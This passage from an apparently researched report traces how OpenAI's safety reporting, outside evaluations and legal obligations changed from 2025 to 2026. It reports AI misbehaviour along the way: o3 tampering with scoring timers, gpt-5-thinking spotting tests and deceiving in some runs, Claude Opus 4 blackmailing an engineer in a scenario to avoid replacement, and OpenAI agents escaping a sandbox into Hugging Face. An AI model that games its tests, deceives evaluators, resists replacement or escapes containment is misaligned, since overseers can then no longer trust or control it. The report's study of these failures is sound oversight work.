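Some outlets had weaker evidence for presenting the hub as a response to criticism. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches AI safety hub* said it followed growing criticism of OpenAI's testing, especially after inappropriate ChatGPT responses in late 2023. Those responses came about a year and a half before the hub, whereas the GPT-4o affair came only weeks before it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* mentioned poor safety results for a Google model, a missed deadline at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and a Financial Times report on rushed testing. These events show that the whole industry was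 under pressure, but not why OpenAI acted.

OpenAI described the hub as part of a "company-wide effort to communicate more proactively about safety". It said it also wanted to make its models' performance easier to follow over time and to support transparency across the field. It did not mention GPT-4.1's missing system card or CNBC. The quoted phrase is consistent with Heidecke's admission about o1, but equally with OpenAI's 2 May promise to tell users more about changes to ChatGPT. If the controversy over ChatGPT's flattery prompted the hub, criticism still played a part, but it was criticism of the model's behaviour rather than of OpenAI's safety reporting.

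### A table in place of a report

A system card lets readers judge a release when it happens, including OpenAI's reasons for going ahead. A running table like the hub can show whether a model has become less safe since launch. This was useful because ChatGPT's models change between major releases, as the GPT-4o update had just shown. But the hub didn't address the criticism of GPT-4.1, which was that OpenAI had released it without a system card.

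Researchers also need more than scores. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quoted, argued that the people who need this information are a small minority who track the technology to prevent serious harm. Such readers would want to know how OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous capabilities, or why it thought no such tests were necessary. The hub included neither explanation, and its scores appeared a month after the model's release.

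Companies have an incentive to publish tables of percentages instead of detailed reports, because tables are much less likely to cause a scandal. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, which described a fictional scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The headlines were alarming, and some people attacked the company for what it had disclosed. Goldman worried that the backlash would discourage other labs from being as open.

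### Cards and updates since the launch

Little public evidence shows how often OpenAI updated the hub. An undated tutorial by an outsider, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, lists tests that were not on the page at launch. One is Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult, many-turn conversations that OpenAI was using in its cards by October 2025, so OpenAI seems to have updated the hub at least once, some months after opening it. OpenAI still listed the hub among its safety work in an October 2025 brochure.

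Keeping such a table current takes more than adding a column for each new model. In a card from August 2026, OpenAI cautioned that readers should not generally compare scores from different cards directly, because its policies, graders and test sets change. If a model scored 95% on last year's questions and its successor scores 90% on harder ones, the successor may well be safer. To keep the comparison fair, OpenAI would have to run every new test on the old models too.

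OpenAI increasingly published updated scores in addenda to its system cards instead. The GPT-5.1 addendum gave OpenAI's "updated baseline safety metrics" for the new versions, much as the company had intended the hub to do.

The company also began to publish cards for models meant for developers, like GPT-4.1. It had given GPT-4.1 no card in April 2025, and does not appear to have published one before it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, included tests of harmful conversations. OpenAI did not think these tests reflected the risks of a model that it would never use as a general chatbot, but it published them partly "for consistency with our general practice".

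The more powerful "Pro" versions remained an exception. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Pro was probably the world's best model for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and coordinating cyberattacks. As far as its authors knew, OpenAI had run no safety tests on Pro. They added in a correction that Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro and that others had already noticed the problem.

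OpenAI had explained in its card for GPT-5 why it did not repeat the tests on the Pro version. Pro was the same model with a setting that makes it do more computation in parallel, so OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as "strong proxies". This is fairly convincing for refusals, which probably depend mostly on training that both versions share, but less convincing for dangerous capabilities. If a model solves a hard laboratory problem in 30% of attempts, a parallel system that makes eight independent attempts and can always recognise a correct one would succeed 94% of the time. Real systems gain less, because their attempts tend to fail in similar ways and they can't always tell which answer is right. But OpenAI's framework calls for testing models at their strongest settings, which for these products would mean Pro.

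The complaint of April 2025 still applied to some of OpenAI's strongest products almost a year later, because cards for the Pro models were missing. OpenAI may have tested these models without publishing the results.

By autumn 2026 OpenAI had a separate website for its cards, *Deployment safety*, which covers how released models perform in tests, what risks the company measures and how it tries to improve. The latest entries include cards for an image generator and for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, and an addendum for an October update to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI evidently now publishes cards for more than its frontier models. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company web pages, recorded in September 2026 that OpenAI's main Safety page directed readers to this "deployment safety hub".

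The new site is closer to what critics wanted in 2025, because it is organised around reports on individual models and updates. Its recommended further reading does not include the 2025 hub. Outsiders can also use a full report to hold OpenAI to its framework. For instance, in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained why it thought the framework did not require extra cyber safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this reading was wrong and that OpenAI had violated SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). That law has required some publication since January 2026, so the cards from 2025 are better evidence of what OpenAI did voluntarily.

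### Verdict on the hub and the cards

It is **possible** that complaints about missing reports influenced the hub. The complaints came before the hub, and OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.1 on the day it added the model to ChatGPT. But the hub did not provide the report that critics had asked for, and the GPT-4o affair explains OpenAI's new interest in communication at least as well as the complaints do.

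The claim that CNBC's article caused OpenAI to create the hub is unsupported, because the company had too little time to build it after the article appeared. CNBC's earlier questions may have affected the launch date, but OpenAI has not published the internal schedule that would show whether the date moved after CNBC called.

The wider use of system cards matches the criticism better than the hub does and has lasted longer. Influence is again only **possible**, because OpenAI described the cards as its general practice and did not credit anyone who had objected to GPT-4.1.

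## What outside evaluators asked for and what they got

OpenAI itself chose and ran the tests behind the Safety Evaluations Hub. Before major launches, it also invites a few outside organisations to test its models. In April 2025, some of the people involved in this testing and a former employee complained that safety testing was becoming too quick or too shallow. By August, OpenAI was giving outside evaluators much more information, and the evaluators' requests explain this better than the public complaints do.

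### The complaints of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had been given six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that they now sometimes had less than a week, and that one of them called this "reckless".

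The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps with tests made up of fixed questions, but it helps less with preparing training data for one dangerous skill or having outside experts examine a model. OpenAI had reportedly done that slower work only on older, weaker models.

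OpenAI gave a fuller explanation four days later, in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them. A company that releases several models a year can't spend six months testing each one, which explains the shorter tests. But OpenAI sets its own release schedule, so the explanation doesn't show that the tests were long enough.

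The evaluation group METR had 15 days to test o3 and o4-mini, somewhat longer than the newspaper's sources described. OpenAI released both models on 16 April. METR tested earlier checkpoints (versions saved before the final one), and OpenAI shared only some of its internal test results.

METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one exercise, where o3 had to make code run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. A model that cheats to raise its score might also sandbag, or hide its abilities, if that served its goals. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that it might not show up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR added that outsiders who test only a finished model can give only limited assurances.

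OpenAI included these remarks in its system card. In the same card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggested that reading the models' reasoning might help assess the risk. OpenAI therefore knew by mid-April what two of its invited evaluators lacked.

### Adler's objection on fine-tuning

Steven Adler, the former product-safety lead, was concerned about fine-tuning, further training on a narrow set of examples. A model that does badly on virology questions might do well after a few days of training on similar ones, so testing it before fine-tuning can underestimate how capable someone could make it. Under the beta framework, OpenAI planned to fine-tune its models for dangerous abilities before testing them.

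Adler admired that plan. He wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing such specialised versions, but that it was not clear the company was doing so. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. One commenter on Adler's post recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. According to the commenter, the colleagues agreed that it eventually would.

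In version 2, OpenAI narrowed the commitment. Testers should adapt their methods to the access that attackers are expected to have, for instance by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can retrain it. According to Goldman and Kahn, Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Their paraphrase, that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, slightly overstates the change because the commitment still covers models whose weights will be released.

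OpenAI's narrower rule has some logic, because ChatGPT users can't retrain the model, so testing a retrained version would measure abilities that ordinary users can't reach. But thieves could steal the weights and retrain the model. Fine-tuning also shows how close a model is to a dangerous ability, which would give OpenAI earlier warning about its next model.

### METR's access to o3 and GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, before its release in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November.

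| | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 days | Three weeks | Two weeks |
| The model's reasoning | METR looked for sandbagging in the outputs | Visible in some tests | Visible from the second day, used for a sample |
| Background information | Some internal test results, with help interpreting them | All the key information METR requested | Answers to METR's checklist, the most critical within five days |
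| Publication | METR's own report and a summary by OpenAI | METR's own report, with some details removed after OpenAI's review | METR's own report, after OpenAI's review and approval |

The largest improvement was METR's access to the model's reasoning. METR used an automated monitor to check 789 runs by gpt-5-thinking and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they found that the model sometimes identified that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run, it correctly named the METR exercise it was working on.

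Apollo Research also received access to the model's reasoning, but with a rate limit. In tests designed to provoke deception, it found that gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. But Apollo could see in the reasoning that the model often considered what a grader would want, which made it harder to tell whether the lower rate reflected real honesty or good behaviour during a test.

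OpenAI gave METR the background information through a new "assurance checklist". METR asked, for example, whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning, and whether staff knew of any results that contradicted METR's. OpenAI answered no to both. METR can't check these answers, and wrote of the November version that it assumed they were true. The answers are still useful, because making a specific false statement to an evaluator is riskier for a company than staying silent.

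METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward". METR had much more confidence in its conclusions than in those of earlier pre-launch evaluations, largely because of the background information. But it pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed. The risks it was studying, such as a model speeding up AI research or sabotaging it, could arise inside OpenAI before any launch. METR wanted assessments before or during training, or at least ones that left a margin for further development.

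OpenAI partly met that request in November. METR forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, and OpenAI gave it confidential information to check the assumptions. The forecast would still fail if OpenAI made a sudden breakthrough, and METR hoped to work with developers to spot one early.

Testing time did not improve in the same way. OpenAI allowed an extra week for testing GPT-5, but not for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. METR received a first version of the newer model on 4 November and a second on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR could see the model's reasoning for only 81 runs, and wrote that its evidence against deliberate underperformance by the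 model was weak.

OpenAI has continued to provide this deeper access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Neither side has fully explained why access improved after April 2025. OpenAI later wrote that showing evaluators the reasoning let them identify sandbagging or scheming that they might otherwise miss. METR had made the same argument about o3, but OpenAI did not credit METR. OpenAI had its own reason to look for sandbagging, since version 2 commits the company to finding ways around it. That would explain why OpenAI wanted the tests, but not why it let outsiders read the reasoning. The background information is easier to explain, because OpenAI's account says METR had requested it.

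### The review of the gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that if attackers retrained the models, it could not add protections or withdraw access afterwards.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI made the larger model as dangerous as it could. They imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They then trained the model in three ways:

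- To remove its refusals, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities.
- For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. They also had o3 insert mistakes into laboratory instructions and trained gpt-oss to find them.
- For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

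The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

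OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger from open models, because OpenAI did not retrain the rivals in the same way. The comparison with o3 could understate the danger, because it is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below the High threshold, a decision AI Lab Watch had questioned.

Nobody can know whether a cleverer team would have got more capability out of the model. Few organisations outside the large AI companies can run this kind of fine-tuning experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its method instead of repeating it. Over several weeks, it showed them test runs and details of the training, and collected their recommendations. OpenAI wrote that their feedback "led to changes in the final adversarial fine-tuning process".

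OpenAI also published its response to the advice. An appendix to the model card separately lists the recommendations OpenAI implemented and those it did not adopt, with its reasons for declining the latter. Few of its other responses to criticism are so easy to trace, since companies rarely publish the advice they reject. But OpenAI had designed the experiment and decided which recommendations to accept, so the assessors could improve the evidence for the release but had no power to stop it.

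Adler's complaint about fine-tuning in April does not seem to have prompted OpenAI to fine-tune gpt-oss for these tests in August. The version of the framework he was criticising already promised such tests for models with released weights, and OpenAI described them as consistent with its "longstanding views" on open models. Adler's objection concerned models whose weights OpenAI keeps to itself, and the gpt-oss tests did not restore the commitment to test fine-tuned versions of those models. METR has since given his argument some support by suggesting, after it tested GPT-5, that evaluators might need stronger fine-tuning as models approach dangerous levels of capability.

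### What evaluators agree to

As OpenAI showed evaluators more, it wanted more control over what they published. METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on the November evaluation because METR had received sensitive information. This requirement raised a question about how independent the evaluators were.

OpenAI addressed it on 19 November 2025 in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The post describes three kinds of outside work: independent tests such as METR's, reviews of method such as the one for gpt-oss, and "probing" by specialists. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had biology experts try out their own scenarios on a version that did not refuse requests, then judge how much it would help a novice. OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts with evaluators, including these terms:

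- Evaluators may publish their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve it in writing.
- Anything they learn from a model that is not yet public is confidential.
- The terms of the agreement are themselves confidential.
- Under one extract, most confidentiality ends after two years, though trade secrets stay protected.

The public is least likely to hear about a problem with a model while its launch could still be stopped. Suppose an evaluator finds a week before launch that a model gives real help with making a pathogen. The evaluator can warn OpenAI but needs its permission to warn anyone else. After the launch, the evaluator can repeat the test on the public model, but that may not be possible if the finding depended on the model's reasoning or on a version without refusals.

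METR's experience was better than the contract terms might suggest. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave its judgments about risk alone, and METR did not change any conclusions after the review in November. For the GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts the group had made: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He wrote that they had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. But METR also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

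OpenAI also says that it offers all its evaluators money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but uses access and computing credit from the companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Even an unpaid evaluator needs OpenAI's goodwill to test the next model.

OpenAI answered the criticism that outsiders could not tell what evaluators had agreed to by publishing the extracts. The contracts were confidential, so an evaluator would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish extracts itself. But OpenAI announced no change to the terms, and it has not addressed the main complaint of April 2025 by promising evaluators a minimum number of days.

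### Invited reviewers and public critics

Invited reviewers had more visible influence than public critics. OpenAI's own accounts are direct evidence that METR's requests determined what background information METR received about GPT-5, and that the assessors' advice changed the gpt-oss tests. METR and Apollo probably also influenced OpenAI's decision to let them read GPT-5's reasoning. Both had pointed out the need for such access in April, OpenAI had published their remarks, and both had access by August.

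The claim that Adler's objection led to the gpt-oss tests is unsupported. The claim that the Financial Times report made OpenAI give evaluators more time is also unsupported, since METR had two weeks in November, about as long as it had for o3. Concern about evaluators' independence may have led OpenAI to publish the contract extracts, but the company named no critic and said only that it was acting "in the spirit of transparency".

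Part of the difference comes from what each group asked for. METR wanted answers to a list of questions, which OpenAI's staff could provide in a few days without delaying a launch. More testing time could set OpenAI back weeks in its race with competitors, and fine-tuning every major model would take researchers' time and computing power. METR also made a more demanding request, for earlier evaluations, which OpenAI met only in part. Being invited may therefore matter less than asking for something OpenAI can easily provide.

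The public record is also biased towards invited reviewers, because OpenAI publishes summaries of their work and has a reason to show that it listens to them. If newspaper criticism made OpenAI's managers more willing to agree to METR's requests, a system card would not show it. OpenAI had been working with METR since GPT-4, well before the Financial Times story, but the story may have strengthened METR's position.

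In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI widened that monitoring in the same months as it was dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is again hard to tell whether the review led to the change.

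## Law and regulators as the cause of change

Regulators can demand information from OpenAI, while the evaluators it invites can only request it. Since January 2026, California has required OpenAI to publish and follow a safety policy, and a European Union code has similar requirements. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also attached conditions to the company's restructuring in 2025. These obligations best explain several changes that might otherwise look like responses to critics. But critics also promoted the California law, and later used it to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

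### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, such a company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year;
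- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

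The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially misleading statements about safety. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so the law covers much smaller disasters.

SB 53 largely lets companies write their own rules. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum fine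 is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. It mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, with an exception for some behaviour during safety tests. OpenAI did not have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law therefore can't explain why OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

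A month later OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the request "a surprising 180". By then OpenAI was tightening its own controls, which Fortune (2026) reported had taken "substantial engineering work". Such a law would make rivals pay for similar precautions, so the request could reflect commercial interest as well as concern about safety.

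The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. For their most capable models, companies that sign must write a safety framework, report on each model and assess four "systemic risks": cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

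### How the Frontier Governance Framework follows the law

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before the Commission could begin to impose fines. In it, the company identifies the document as its "Frontier AI Framework" under California law and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. Much of the text follows the legal requirements closely.

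| Subject | Legal requirement | OpenAI's text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks | EU Code: four systemic risks | The same four |
| Thresholds | SB 53: define them, possibly in tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control |
| Outside assessment | SB 53: describe the use of third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts |
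| Internal use | SB 53: describe how the company manages the risks, including models that get round oversight | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they get round oversight |
| Changes | SB 53: publish them with reasons within 30 days | A changelog with reasons within 30 days |

The new document's top two tiers for biology repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. OpenAI did not develop new science for the document. Its legal department oversees updates, and the board's Safety and Security Committee sees material changes.

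Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's nonprofit, called the new document a "watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework". It pointed out that the document contains no promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical capability. It also pointed out that the document largely covers released models, while the Preparedness Framework also applies to models used internally. The campaign objected to the word "may" in the passage on outside experts, and objected that the Safety Advisory Group is no longer responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

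The objection about halting development is the strongest. The new framework forbids OpenAI to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but does not require the company to stop building one. The objection about outside testing is weaker, because version 2 of the Preparedness Framework already left such testing to OpenAI's discretion. The Safety Advisory Group still has a role, since its recommendations inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk.

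OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so it has not withdrawn the stronger promises in it. But SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, and OpenAI has designated a separate, weaker document. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without adequate safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework but not necessarily SB 53. The state could still object if OpenAI misled the public about this, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers a company's management of catastrophic risk in general.

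A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 reduces this problem by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover, but a company can meet the requirement on outside testing by writing only that it may ask for such tests. The audits that legislators removed from the bill would have made this harder.

### Persuasion, from tracked risk to "harmful manipulation"

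OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows what law added after criticism alone had failed. OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion in April 2025, and by then its recent models had already reached medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a high rating would have blocked a release until OpenAI added protections that lowered the rating to medium.

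Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies stopped prioritizing risks just as their models came close to posing them. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. An anonymous safety researcher outside the company found this reasonable, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than biological weapons or hacking.

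At the time, the law was not pushing OpenAI firmly in the other direction. Goldman and Kahn reported complaints from some members of the European Parliament that the latest draft of the EU Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI and the EU's drafters may both have doubted that such tests worked, or both may have responded to industry pressure. But the final code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's May 2026 document includes it.

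| | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Persuasion by a model | Outside the framework | Influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns |
| Levels | Low to critical | None | None so far |
| Main method | Tests before release | Usage rules and investigations | Monitoring after release |
| Result that stops a launch | A high score after protections | None | None specified |

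OpenAI has therefore only partly reversed its decision to drop persuasion. It has accepted that manipulation is a systemic risk but has not restored a test that could delay a launch. It describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is close to what it argued when it dropped persuasion. Its definition of manipulation also focuses on public opinion and democratic processes, so a chatbot that manipulates one lonely user would fit it poorly.

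SB 53 can't explain even this partial return of persuasion, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. The definition covers weapons, crimes and cyberattacks committed by a model without meaningful supervision, and models that escape control. The remaining candidate is the EU Code, one of the two laws OpenAI says the document is meant to satisfy. Critics had publicly objected for more than a year to persuasion's removal from the Preparedness Framework, and it is still missing.

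### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first launch it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied this rating as a precaution, as it had with GPT-5's biology rating.

The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of failing to apply the protections its policy requires against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53.

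The dispute was over whether a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to require these protections. OpenAI argued that they are necessary only when the rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked it.

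Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Calvin was not neutral, since Encode had co-sponsored SB 53. But an assessment written long before the dispute gives OpenAI some support. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that a High cyber rating would "probably" require protections against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. The wording was therefore unclear to at least one careful reader, but OpenAI had ten months to fix it before the rule first mattered.

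OpenAI's defence relied on long-range autonomy, an ability it had stopped tracking. Version 2 had moved it to the Research Categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disliked that decision because autonomy was "emerging rapidly". Without a threshold, outsiders had no fixed standard for checking OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

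The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, and OpenAI does not appear to have revised the disputed wording. In May OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its policy under SB 53, and that document does not contain the disputed rule, so the same complaint about a later model would be harder to base on SB 53.

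The Midas Project's complaint may have encouraged this separation by showing that an imprecise sentence in the Preparedness Framework could expose OpenAI to fines. The order of events is consistent with this. But OpenAI also needed a public summary for the EU, and a lawyer could have noticed that risk without the complaint.

### Missing risk tiers and the state's lawsuit

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring the new document and violating SB 53 at least three times. It said OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but these have no category for loss of control. The company said it was confident it complied with the law.

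The complaint is weak on manipulation, because OpenAI never set tiers for it, but stronger on loss of control. OpenAI writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that it need not assign one to every model. But it also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and SB 53 requires a published summary of the results of such assessments. If OpenAI made the estimate, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have departed from its own framework. Its assessments of AI self-improvement cover part of loss of control, but not whether a model can deceive its developers or evade monitoring.

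When California did sue OpenAI, it relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. This doesn't rule out a claim based on SB 53, because the unfair competition law also allows claims based on breaches of other laws.

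California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, complaining that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a regulator with subpoena power had trouble getting information that OpenAI did not want to give. The suit came too late to explain the safety changes that OpenAI announced between August and early November, but the investigation could have added to the pressure for some of them.

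### The 2025 restructuring

Regulators had more success when OpenAI needed their consent. A nonprofit controlled the company that sells ChatGPT, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control to make it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan because the nonprofit is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters in California.

In April 2025 the Not For Private Gain campaign published an open letter, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, asking both attorneys general to stop the plan. On 5 May, less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control after all, which was the letter's main demand. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

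However, Bonta's investigation began well before the letter. In October 2025 he said it had lasted "over the last year and a half", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). That would put its start about a year before the letter. The campaign may have strengthened the attorneys general's position or drawn their attention to particular risks, but it did not prompt the investigation.

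Other events also shaped the negotiations. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary in *Too Much Chatter?*, both attorneys general reminded OpenAI's board in September 2025 that the plan was "subject to review" and raised reports of chatbots harming children. One of the final conditions requires OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers, and those reports explain that condition better than the campaign does.

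The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The conditions most relevant to safety were:

- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
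- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require protections, up to halting a model's release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year.

Not For Private Gain had wanted to stop the restructuring but got conditions on it instead. It called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but considered the rule on directors' decisions the most valuable concession.

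OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. At first the company could have withdrawn that power whenever it liked, but after October 2025 doing so would have broken an agreement with two states.

### Kolter's testimony and the committee's limits

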